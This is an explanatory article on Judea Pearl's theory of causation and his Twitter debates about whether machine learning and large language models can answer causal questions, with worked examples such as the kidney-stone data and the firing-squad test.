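# Judea Pearl's Twitter advocacy on causality and machine learning

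## Pearl, his theory of causation and his use of Twitter

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on how machines can reason under uncertainty. He has since become at least as prominent for his mathematical theory of cause and effect, which he has argued for on Twitter (now X), as @yudapearl, since at least 2018. His main claim there is that nobody can answer a causal question from data alone, however much they have. He criticises researchers in machine learning, statistics and economics who, in his view, work as if they could.

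Pearl studied electrical engineering and physics and worked on computer memory in industry before joining UCLA in 1970, according to his autobiographical sketch, *Judea Pearl*. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, graphs that let a program compute, for example, the probability of a disease from a set of symptoms without storing a probability for every combination of disease and symptoms. In a 2019 interview, published as *Causal Inference* (2022), Pearl recalled that he and his colleagues always drew these graphs with causes pointing to effects, but did not dare to write down the causal assumptions: "We believed we were doing statistics, not causation." He spent the 1990s writing them down and published *Causality* in 2000. *The Book of Why*, written with Dana Mackenzie, came out in May 2018 and was his first book for a general audience, according to *Artificial intelligence pioneer's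 new book examines the science of cause and effect* (2018), a notice from his engineering school, UCLA Samueli.

### The ladder of causation

The theory starts from a ranking of questions, which Pearl calls the ladder of causation. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate it with a shop. On the first rung, seeing, a manager wants to know how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy dental floss. The manager can answer this from past sales alone by computing the share of toothpaste buyers who also bought floss. In symbols, this is P(floss | toothpaste), the probability of floss given that one sees toothpaste.

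The second rung is doing, which covers questions such as what would happen to floss sales if the manager doubled the price of toothpaste. The records may well include weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much, but something caused the increase, perhaps a shortage that also raised prices in every other shop and left customers nowhere cheaper to go. If the manager simply decides to double the price, customers can still buy cheaper toothpaste elsewhere. Pearl writes questions about such interventions with a new symbol, do(x), which means setting a variable to the value x from outside. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when somebody does that, and it can differ from P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x happened to occur.

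The third rung, imagining, concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. These questions are counterfactual, and even a perfect experiment can fail to answer them. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

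In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) states the general rule that answering a question on one rung requires information from that rung or a higher one. He bases his charge that deep learning is "curve fitting" on this rule. The rule doesn't always require an experiment, because knowledge of how the data arose also counts as information. A manager who understands why prices rose in the past may be able to work out the effect of a new price from old sales figures. Most of Pearl's technical work concerns when this is possible.

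### Diagrams, equations and the do-operator

Pearl has two ways of writing down such knowledge so that it can be used. A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The strong assumptions come from the arrows the researcher leaves out, for example that recovery doesn't affect treatment and that the two have no hidden common cause. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which determines its value from its causes and from unmeasured background factors. Each equation works only from cause to effect, so one can't rearrange an equation in which rain makes mud into one in which mud makes rain.

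To compute the effect of the do-operator, do(x), one replaces the equation that normally determines X with X = x and leaves every other equation in the model alone. In the diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point into X. In the 2019 interview, Pearl traced the idea to two sources in economics, Trygve Haavelmo's work of 1943 and a 1960 paper in which Robert Strotz and Herman Wold "wiped out" equations to simulate the fixing of a price.

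Counterfactuals come from the same surgery, with one step before it. Take a man called Joe who had two years of college, and ask what he would earn had he finished all four. Suppose, with invented numbers, that salary in thousands of dollars equals 30, plus 5 for each year of college, plus a background term U for everything else about the person. Joe earns 48, so his U must be 8. Now replace his two years by four, keep his U at 8, and the equation yields 58. Pearl's general formula is

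Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

The value Y would have had under x, for a person with background u, is found by solving the altered model M_x for that same person. The calculation required the equation itself, or at least some knowledge of its form, because a bare diagram with an arrow from college to salary would not have been enough.

### A worked example: kidney stones

The gap between the first two rungs is easiest to see in a case of Simpson's paradox, the name for an association that vanishes or reverses when one splits a population into groups. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared treatments for kidney stones. Of 350 patients who had open surgery, 273 were free of stones, or nearly so, after three months. The figure for keyhole surgery was 289 out of 350. The computer scientist Léon Bottou, in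 *Confounding* (2018), sets out the same patients by the size of their stones:

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery has a better record than open surgery overall, but a worse one when small and large stones are counted separately. Doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, so three quarters of open operations were on large stones, compared with less than a quarter of keyhole operations. Large stones are harder to treat with either method. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of both the treatment a patient got and its outcome.

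In a diagram, stone size has an arrow to treatment and another to success, and treatment has an arrow to success. Pearl's back-door criterion, from 1993, is a rule for reading off such a diagram which variables to adjust for. They must not be effects of the treatment, and between them they must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path runs through stone size, so stone size will do. The effect of the treatment is then

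P(success | do(treatment)) = Σ P(success | treatment, size) × P(size)

where the sum runs over the two sizes. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. For open surgery this gives 81/87 × 357/700 + 192/263 × 343/700, or 83.3%. For keyhole surgery it gives 234/270 × 357/700 + 55/80 × 343/700, or 77.9%. The two treatments have all but swapped their scores. The success rates within each size are the same as before; the only thing that changed is the weights. The overall column weights small and large stones as they happened to occur under each treatment, while the formula weights them as they occurred among all the patients, which is the mix one would get by giving everybody the same operation.

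Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, shows why one should not always split the data as finely as possible. The numbers in the table could stay the same while the two columns stood for something the treatment itself changes, such as the patient's blood pressure afterwards. The treatment would then work partly by changing blood pressure, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would leave out that part of its effect. The right comparison in this case is the overall one, and the treatment with 83% is better.

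The argument has two premises. The first, that both diagrams fit the same numbers, is a mathematical fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) notes that any data one of these structures can generate could also have been generated by the other. The second premise is that the diagrams lead to opposite decisions, as they do here. It follows that no calculation on the table can settle whether to adjust, even if the table covered seven million patients.

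A doctor can tell which case applies from the order of events, since stones have a size before anybody operates and blood pressure is measured after treatment, but that order is not in the table either. Timing is also not a safe guide in general. Pearl describes a case in which the third variable comes before the treatment and one should still not adjust for it. One hidden factor affects both the treatment and the third variable, and a second, unrelated hidden factor affects both the third variable and the outcome. Without adjustment, the two factors stay unrelated and cause no bias. Adjusting for the third variable makes them related, much as two independent coin tosses become related once somebody reveals that at least one came up tails, and this creates a false association between treatment and outcome.

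The 83.3% figure also assumes that stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success, and the table isn't enough to check this. Pearl says that when arrows link all three variables in a diagram, as they do here, the assumptions have no testable consequences and the result rests on them entirely. Bottou suggests one way the assumption could fail. If an experienced surgeon was available only on some days, this could have affected both which operation the doctors chose and how well it went, and the ranking might reverse again. Allocating patients at random would have removed this concern. Assumptions are easier to test in larger diagrams with more missing arrows, because each missing arrow can imply that certain variables will be unrelated in the data.

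Sometimes no set of measured variables satisfies the back-door criterion. For these cases Pearl devised the do-calculus, three rules for turning an expression that contains do(x) into one that contains only ordinary probabilities. He and his student Ilya Shpitser proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that if they can't remove the do, no other method can identify the effect from observational data without stronger assumptions. The rules work from a causal diagram, which the researcher has to supply.

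### The account

Pearl became active on Twitter after *The Book of Why* appeared. In *Winter Greetings from the UCLA Causality Blog*, posted on 13 December 2018, Pearl (2018) apologised to readers for neglecting the blog and explained that he had been busy for the past five months with conversations on @yudapearl. He also published a searchable file of "all my 750 tweets". If most of them date from those months, he was posting about five times a day.

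He suggested two uses for the file. Readers could search it for "talking points, adages and arguments in the defense of causal inference", and they could study how "neighboring cultures" think, in which he included statistics, epidemiology, economics, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The topics he listed, which recur in his later disputes, include transparency (whether a reader can see and judge the assumptions), testability (whether data could contradict them) and manipulability (whether something nobody can set at will, such as a person's race, can count as a cause). The file suits the first use better than the second, because Pearl's own tweets are a good guide to his thinking but presumably show those fields mostly through his replies to them.

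A post of 8 January 2019 is fairly typical of Pearl's manner on Twitter. The statistician Andrew Gelman had reviewed *The Book of Why*, and Pearl told his followers that the review mattered because "it represents an attitude that paralyzes wide circles of statistical researchers". He tagged the post #Bookofwhy and linked to his first reply and two related posts. Pearl (2019) then pasted the tweet, with its date and time, into a comment on Gelman's blog, and reposted parts of the discussion on his own blog. He also brings topics from Twitter to his blog. When he published an interview with David Hand, a former president of the Royal Statistical Society, he remarked that many of Hand's questions kept coming up in his Twitter conversations (*What Statisticians Want to Know about Causal Inference*, Pearl, 2020).

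He also answers readers, often by sending them to something he wrote. In one post, he tells someone that in three decades he has "not found anything clearer, more rigorous or friendlier" than Chapter 4 of *Primer*, a textbook he wrote with two co-authors, and adds a free link. The post survives as a copy from June 2020 on *Discussing*, a page of the Artificial Intelligence World Society.

Pearl posts longer arguments as numbered threads, sometimes in response to a new paper and often with a link to one of his technical reports. He puts these reports on his website under a serial number, whether or not a journal accepts them. In the 2019 interview, he said that most of them had ended up in journals, but that the "juicy ones" had not, because they contain "heretical ideas or bold criticism of revered leaders in the field". He said he was still waiting for a courageous editor to publish those.

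Pearl also uses the account to post about subjects other than causal inference. Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations from public figures, has copies of his posts from April 2023 on antisemitism in universities, Jewish studies at UCLA and the history of the Holocaust. These few posts can't show how much of the account is about such subjects.

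## Threads on what machine learning can learn from data

Pearl's best-known criticism of machine learning is that it is curve fitting, meaning that researchers fit a function to observed data and so stay on the first rung of the ladder. He was already making this criticism before he wrote most of his threads. After he spoke at a workshop in December 2017, someone asked whether deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was more than curve fitting, since its practitioners work so hard to avoid fitting their data too closely. In *NIPS 2017*, a follow-up on his blog, Pearl (2017) replied that they are "still optimizing some property of the observed data" and make no reference to the world outside it.

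In a July 2021 thread, he gave the argument behind the label. If two models of how some data arose produce exactly the same probability distribution but imply different answers to a question, a method that receives only the distribution gets the same input whichever model is true. It therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one of them. The argument applies however the method works inside, so a new architecture wouldn't solve the problem.

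### Two arrows, one table

The simplest case is in a thread of November 2020, where Pearl wrote that a neural network shown 10 billion samples of two variables can't choose between X→Y and Y→X. Suppose that X causes Y, with P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. Multiplying these out gives the joint probabilities:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

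Now suppose that Y causes X instead, with P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2. The table is the same. Ten billion samples from either model would contain about four billion cases in which both variables are 1. But the models give different results if somebody sets X to 1 from outside. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8 if X causes Y, but stays at 0.5 if Y causes X, because changing X then has no effect on Y.

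The table does narrow the answer down. X was 1 in half the cases, and Y was 1 in 80% of those, which contributes 0.4. Nobody knows what Y would have been in the other half had X been 1, so that half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9, whatever the diagram, and more samples won't shrink that range.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that such pairs of models are the normal case. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, information from one rung leaves questions on the higher rungs open. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, as a single point does on a dartboard. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) extended the result to neural networks in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They showed that a suitable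 network can represent any structural causal model perfectly on all three rungs, but that training it on observational data will almost never pick out the right one. Their remedy is to build a causal diagram into the network first. An algorithm then checks whether the diagram and the data together determine the effect, and estimates it if they do.

So the logic is sound, but whether a given system receives only rung-1 data remains open. The philosopher Justin Tiehen makes this premise explicit in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, and Pearl has usually been careful about it in print. As Xia and colleagues point out, *The Book of Why* restricts the claim to systems that "use only rung-one data and do not have a causal model". The label "curve fitting" leaves out that condition, and Pearl conceded in 2023 that text doesn't meet it.

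### Getting the direction out of the data

Researchers in causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causal diagrams from data, have several ways of telling X→Y from Y→X. One is to assume that the effect is a straight-line function of the cause plus independent noise, and that the cause and the noise don't both follow the bell curve. Suppose X is −1 or 1 on the toss of a coin, and Y is X plus a second toss, also −1 or 1. The best line for predicting Y from X leaves an error equal to the second toss, which is independent of X. The best line for predicting X from Y is Y/2, and its error is zero when Y is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when Y is 0. That error depends on Y, so only X→Y fits the assumption. If X and the noise had both followed the bell curve, the two directions would have fit equally well.

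The direction of the arrow depends entirely on the assumption. Somebody could have drawn Y first, as −2, 0 or 2, then set X to Y/2 when Y wasn't zero and chosen X by coin toss when it was. The data would be identical, but the arrow would point from Y to X.

A second approach uses data from several environments. For example, X might be 1 in half of cases in the region the table describes, but in 80% of cases in another region. If X causes Y and the mechanism is the same in both regions, P(Y=1 | X=1) stays at 0.8, while the reverse probability, P(X=1 | Y=1), rises from 0.8 to 0.94. To explain this with Y→X, both the frequency of Y and its effect on X must have changed between regions, by exactly the amounts that leave P(Y | X) unchanged. A researcher who assumes that mechanisms change independently will therefore prefer X→Y. Pearl's July argument doesn't cover this case, because the method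 receives two distributions, and the models that agree on the first may disagree on the second.

Pearl has also claimed that Bayesian statistics cannot help choose between the two arrows, because their posterior probabilities will equal their priors. This is true only if both diagrams have the same marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a diagram averaged over all possible values of its parameters. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, showed that the marginal likelihoods can differ even when both diagrams fit every possible dataset equally well. They assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into an effect, so a researcher should hold independent priors about the two. If translating these priors into the opposite direction makes them dependent, some datasets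 will favour one arrow.

One can check this with two binary variables. Suppose that, under each diagram, the researcher regards every value of its three probabilities as equally likely. In a large sample, the marginal likelihood of X→Y divided by that of Y→X is then

P(Y=1) P(Y=0) / [P(X=1) P(X=0)]

For the table above the ratio is 1, and Pearl is right. If X were still 1 half the time but Y were 1 only a tenth of the time, the ratio would be 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, and the probability of X→Y would fall from 50% to about 26%. But the formula no longer includes the sample size, so the probability would still be about 26% after ten billion samples. The preference for one arrow comes from the prior, since the ratio would have been 1 for every table if the researcher had started by regarding all possible joint tables as equally likely.

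The evidence can be much stronger with continuous variables. Dhir and colleagues built a flexible model and tested it on benchmark pairs whose causal direction is known. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored between 78 and 99, with the lowest score on a collection of real-world pairs. Methods with stricter assumptions did well only where those assumptions held. One that assumes additive noise scored 91 on data with additive noise but 26 on another set, which is worse than guessing. All of these results also assume that there is no hidden confounder.

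One can reply on Pearl's behalf that all of these methods bring in assumptions from outside the data. Dhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method's performance depends on how well its prior assumptions match reality. The theorem therefore stands, but a reader would take from the thread that a machine can make no progress until someone gives it a causal diagram, which isn't quite right. A programmer can build a general assumption, such as "mechanisms change independently", into a program once and use it on thousands of problems.

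### Templates and inductive biases

*Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* is Pearl's fullest statement on where such assumptions should come from. He posted the essay on his blog in July 2020 and published it in the *Journal of Causal Inference* the next year. He argues against the view that all knowledge comes from observed data, so that one could reach human intelligence by replaying evolution on a computer. He gives three reasons. First, evolution is too slow, and new problems such as COVID-19 require quick action based on sparse data. Second, knowledge has to be stored in some form, and some forms can't support answers about interventions. Third, people think in terms of cause and effect, so a machine has to explain itself to them in those terms.

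The point about speed is the weakest of these. Natural selection depends on random mutations, whereas the usual way of training a neural network computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error, so we can infer little about the speed of training from the slowness of evolution. The point about stored forms repeats the argument from the ladder of causation and is only as strong as that argument.

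Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected by email in August 2020, and Pearl added the exchange to the post. Bengio asked about a baby, a chimpanzee or a robot that has to discover causes without any theory from a scientist. He argued that such a learner could observe how distributions change when it or others intervene, and that these observations are "still data, just of a richer kind". Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli come to understand the world differently because the baby is born with a richer "template" for organising them. He said causal modelling provides a concrete version of that template. Bengio agreed and said he would class it among "inductive biases", the built-in preferences that let any learning method generalise.

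By this point, Pearl and Bengio disagree on little of substance. Both think the learner needs structure that isn't in the data, and Bengio later co-authored *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They differ on which field contains the other. In the published version, Pearl (2021) says that machine learning should supplement causal inference, and that finding a needle in a haystack is probably impossible "if you haven't seen a needle before".

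In August 2021, Pearl put a similar challenge to a group at Stanford University that had introduced the name "foundation models" for large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. He asked in a thread what principle allowed these models to escape the known limits. The group's report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), contains a partial answer. It calls the models a promising way to cope with distribution shift, where the data a system meets in use differ from its training data, but warns that they may not help with shifts due to spurious correlations. For example, an image classifier may have learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. More varied pictures, with huskies on snow and wolves on grass, would help for the same reason that a second region helped with the two arrows, but the training data may not contain the variety a later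 task will need.

Pearl's question was fair, since the report offers evidence of better performance but not the kind of principle he asked for. It was also somewhat beside the point, because the limits he describes concern what one can guarantee, and the Stanford group was mostly writing about what tends to work. Five years on, researchers still don't have the guarantee. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that foundation models occasionally make unacceptable errors under distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that keeping them robust is more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed one.

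### Reinforcement learning

The curve-fitting label fits reinforcement learning poorly. A reinforcement learning program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, so its data come from interventions. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár (2018), in *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, called Pearl's charge an overstatement that "conveniently ignores" this branch of the field. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the typical rung-2 form of machine learning. Pearl said in 2021 that it reaches rung 2 but not rung 3. He lowered his rating slightly, to "one and three-fourths", in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023).

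Pearl used chess as an example. After many games, a program can learn that move A leads to checkmate more often than move B. But Pearl said this tells it nothing about a third move it hasn't tried, and that without a causal model it can't work out what would happen if it did both A and B after trying each alone.

He is right about combinations. Suppose each of two drugs raises recovery from 40% to 60% when patients take it alone. Together they might raise it to 80%, or interact badly and lower it to 20%, and no number of single-drug trials can show which. A causal diagram alone can't either, because an arrow from each drug to recovery is compatible with both outcomes. The model also has to include something about the form of the equation for recovery.

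The claim about untried moves is too strong. A chess program that has the rules can simulate a new move, though Pearl could count this as support for his view, since the rules are a causal model. But chess programs also evaluate new positions by their resemblance to earlier ones, and they do it well enough to beat any human player. The resemblance isn't guaranteed to hold, but the programs can still infer a good deal about moves they haven't tried.

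A program that prescribes a drug at random has the same limit on rung 3 as a randomised trial. It learns the recovery rates, but not whether a particular patient would have recovered anyway, because nobody can go back and treat the same patient differently. In a simulator, a programmer can restore a saved position, keep the same random numbers and try the other move, which is Pearl's own method for working out a counterfactual. His 2021 verdict therefore holds for programs that act in the real world, but not for those that train in a simulator that can be rewound.

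### Delusions

In a November 2021 thread, Pearl praised the use of the do-operator in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind. The report is about the disadvantage a program has when it learns from recordings of someone else's actions instead of experimenting. It examines what happens when a model is trained to predict an expert's next action and then acts on its own predictions.

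Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random, records the choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize. The correct probability is one half. The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and what was in the opened box, but it has no effect on the model's choice. In symbols, P(prize | choice) = 1 but P(prize | do(choice)) = 1/2. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, an error that Ortega and colleagues call a delusion.

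A longer example shows how the error builds up. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the model also counts the pull as an expert's choice, that multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so the odds double after a losing pull. In one of the three runs printed in the paper, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Another run also settled on a wrong arm. When the researchers treated past pulls as interventions and updated only on the winnings, all three runs ended up mostly on the best arm.

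The same thing can happen to a language model, because its own earlier output is part of the text it continues. In the paper's imagined dialogue, a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer says the menu is tacos. The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation makes the situation clear, and it disappears when there are no hidden confounders.

Pearl had good reason to be pleased. The do-operator marks the step at which the calculation goes wrong, and applying it requires knowing the causal order, since the model's confidence would be justified if the choice of box determined where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues also found a limit very like the one in his threads. They could not say how to train a model to act properly from recordings alone, and they noted that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events wouldn't solve the problem,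 because the hidden confounder would still be there.

Their solution is harder to reconcile with Pearl's view. They let the model act during training and have the expert reveal what the expert would have done at each step. A network trained this way learns to approximate the right interventional probabilities through ordinary error reduction. It is still fitting a curve, but to data deliberately generated at rung 2.

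### Counterfactual explanations

In October 2020 Pearl criticised a paper that uses the vocabulary of rung 3. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers on a way of explaining automated decisions. Their example is Alice, whom a bank has refused a mortgage on the advice of a classifier. A counterfactual explanation tells her the smallest change to her data that would have flipped the result, such as an extra $10,000 of income. Formally, the method looks for the nearest point x′ to her actual data x at which the classifier f gives the desired output:

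minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

This is a question about the classifier, which anyone who can run the classifier can answer without causal knowledge. Pearl's counterfactual would concern what would have happened to Alice had she earned more. In an invented example, the bank approves anyone whose income in thousands plus a tenth of their credit score is at least 120. Alice earns 45 thousand and has a credit score of 650, for a total of 110, so the method recommends earning 10 thousand more. But if every extra thousand also raises her credit score by five points, about 6.7 thousand would be enough. Finding this out requires a structural causal model, as with Joe's salary.

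A criticism along these lines is partly fair. Verma and colleagues list causality among the properties a good explanation should have, and note that Alice can't get a new degree without also getting older. But they treat it as one desirable extra among several, even though advice to a real person depends on it from the start. They also write that counterfactual explanations don't explicitly answer the "why" of a decision, whereas for Pearl, answering "why" is the purpose of counterfactuals.

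His framework matters most for what the review says about discrimination. Verma and colleagues write that a model is biased if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its prediction. That test catches a classifier that uses race directly, but it would pass one that relies on postcode instead, even if race had affected where the applicant lives, because changing the entry for race doesn't change the postcode.

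## Posts and statements on language models and AI risk

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a large collection of text, so ChatGPT looked like a clear example of curve fitting. Pearl posted at least twice that ChatGPT couldn't reason causally, but it could often explain why something had happened or what would have happened otherwise.

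In March 2023, Pearl argued on Twitter with Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia. According to *Limitation of ChatGPT in Causal Inference*, a summary of the exchange, Pearl repeated the position from his earlier threads that a model trained on passive data needs either causal assumptions or experiments to answer causal questions. Fan replied that GPT still did well on "why" and "what if" questions. He suggested that the training text might contain causal examples and counterfactuals, or that the model might be using common sense, matching language patterns, or applying rules of thumb to new cases.

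Fan's first suggestion fits Pearl's argument, because a causal statement in the training text is a causal assumption, whoever wrote it. The other three suggestions don't explain where the common sense or the rules of thumb came from.

The answers surprised other specialists too. Amit Sharma, a causality researcher at Microsoft, recalled on the company's podcast *AI Frontiers* that he had expected to beat ChatGPT easily, since causality "requires you to have interventional data" and language models have only observations. He asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered yes. Thinking that question might be too common, he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it answered no.

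### The firing squad

Pearl publicly changed his position in a September 2023 interview with Mackenzie for *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. He said he had "had to reconsider" his proof that observational studies can't answer causal or counterfactual questions. He hadn't taken into account that the training text might contain causal information, which a program could cite without experiencing the underlying data.

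Pearl's test was a story from the first chapter of *The Book of Why*, in which a captain signals to two soldiers, both fire, and the prisoner dies. The question was whether the prisoner would have lived if soldier 1 had held his fire.

A system that only knows which events go together will wrongly answer that the prisoner would have lived if soldier 1 had not fired. In every execution on record, either both soldiers fired or neither did, so someone who merely sees that soldier 1 didn't fire can correctly conclude that the captain gave no signal and the prisoner is alive. But the counterfactual question starts from the fact that the prisoner is dead, so the captain must have given the signal. If soldier 1 had not fired and nothing else had changed, soldier 2 would still have received the signal and shot, and the prisoner would still have died.

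ChatGPT first digressed about the dangers of shooting people. With more prompting, it said that soldier 2 could still have killed the prisoner if he had received and acted on the same signal. Its final response, which Pearl called an "A+ answer", was that the prisoner would still be dead if each soldier always fires on the signal and one shot is enough. It added that this was a case of overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

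ChatGPT's final answer began "Given the additional information", and that information was the causal model. A system told that each soldier always fires on the signal and that either shot kills has all the information it needs to answer the rung 3 question. Pearl attributed the success to causal information in the training text, but in this test much of that information was in the conversation. ChatGPT still had to reason from the causal model to the answer. A program that could only recite stored facts would have needed this exact case among those facts.

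### Which premise fails

The impossibility argument assumes that the system receives the same input whichever causal model is true, as it does when X→Y and Y→X generate the same data table. If the person who collected the data adds the sentence "I set X by tossing a coin, then waited to see Y," the argument no longer applies, because an honest author could write that only if X wasn't an effect of Y, so the two models now produce different inputs.

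The theorem therefore still holds, but its premise about the data fails. In the interview, Pearl made the stronger claim that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". That goes too far, since the rule always allowed information from a higher rung to answer questions on that rung. A commenter on *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong that praised the interview, made the same point, saying that Pearl had reinterpreted machine learning to fit his framework without changing the framework.

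The argument also applies to text. If people in two worlds wrote the same books, but the books were right about medicine in only one of them, a model trained only on the books would give the same answers in both. European doctors recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a language model trained only on their writings would presumably recommend it too. The summary of the exchange with Fan gives a cruder example, a text that claims a jump from the tenth floor won't kill you.

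A system that runs experiments gets data from rung 2, so the premise fails there as well, even without text. Experiments don't settle every question on rung 3, but they can come close. Suppose 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% recover without it. Of every 100 patients, 90 would recover with the drug, and at most 10 of those 90 would have recovered anyway. The chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered didn't need it is therefore at most one in nine. When both rates are 50%, as in the trial described earlier, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

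The LessWrong post accepts all this and argues for a more general conclusion. A learner can pick up causality from a description of it in text, from its own actions, or from records of what other agents knew, did and got. The post adds that one can rewrite any causal model as an ordinary statistical model with extra variables. For example, one can add a switch S that is on when somebody sets X from outside and off otherwise. Then

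P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, S = on)

and the right-hand side is an ordinary conditional probability. This is correct, but it doesn't dissolve the ladder. In purely observational data the switch is always off, so the data contain no cases from which to estimate the right-hand side. The rewriting is still useful because it shows what a learner needs from its text or its experiments, namely some information about what happens when the switch is on.

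Records of other agents are the least reliable of the three sources, because the agents may have known something the records leave out, as the expert did in DeepMind's example of the prize and the frog.

Another commenter on the post went further and argued that even passive observation would be enough if sufficiently detailed. An ideal learner that considered every possible theory would find the laws of physics, because they predict best, and could then simulate events that didn't happen. The argument has some merit, because the commenter wants to add more variables, while Pearl's threads are about adding more samples of the same ones. Recording the surgeon in the kidney stone data, for example, would remove one hidden confounder. But several theories may still fit everything the learner observes, and an ideal learner of this kind chooses between them by preferring simpler ones. That preference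 is an assumption from outside the data, like the priors of the causal discovery methods.

### Reciting or reasoning

Pearl kept two of his criticisms in 2023. He said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own into which it can fit new knowledge. He also said that it doesn't generalise, so a user who asks about another problem with the same causal structure, "say about inoculations", has to prompt it again from scratch.

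The second criticism combines two failings that Pearl's account of his test doesn't separate. One is a failure to carry a lesson from one conversation into the next, a memory problem that a chatbot's makers might fix by storing notes. The other is a failure of causal reasoning, in which the chatbot doesn't recognize that two nurses who each give a sufficient dose of vaccine are in the same position as two soldiers.

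Zečević and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, offered a theory of how a model could talk about causes without reasoning about them. They defined a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. For instance, whether a text contains the sentence "altitude affects temperature" depends on what its author knows about altitude and temperature. A language model trained on many such texts learns which causal statements go with which words, and so learns associations between causal facts. Zečević and colleagues conjectured that language models rely on these associations whenever they answer causal questions correctly, and concluded from their tests that the models of the time were even "weak" parrots.

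The theory is close to Pearl's concession. It predicts that a language model that only parrots text will do well on relationships people have written about and badly on new ones.

Sharma and his colleagues tested models from the same period and got better results. Methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked the right causal direction for 97% of pairs of variables, 13 points more than the best existing algorithm. They also scored 92% on counterfactual questions, 20 points above the previous best, and 86% on deciding whether an event in a short story was necessary or sufficient for the outcome. The 97% figure could reflect parroting, because a model that reads the names "altitude" and "temperature" can answer from general knowledge without any measurements. The causal discovery methods in the previous section had the measurements but no names. The researchers also tried datasets created after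 the models' training had ended, and concluded that memorised datasets couldn't explain all of the success, though they still found unpredictable failures.

CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in the same year, has over 10,000 questions across the three rungs. A program turns a small causal diagram with probabilities attached into a story in ordinary English, then adds a yes-or-no question whose answer it has computed with Pearl's rules. Some of the stories use invented words, so a model can't rely on general knowledge to answer. GPT-4 got about 62% right, and about 70% when the researchers prompted it to work through the steps of a causal analysis, compared with about 50% for guessing.

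These scores are three years old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so they are poor evidence of what models can't do today. The questions also mix causal reasoning with arithmetic. A model that can write and run programs has a large advantage on the arithmetic, and a higher score gained this way might show little about how well it understands the causal part.

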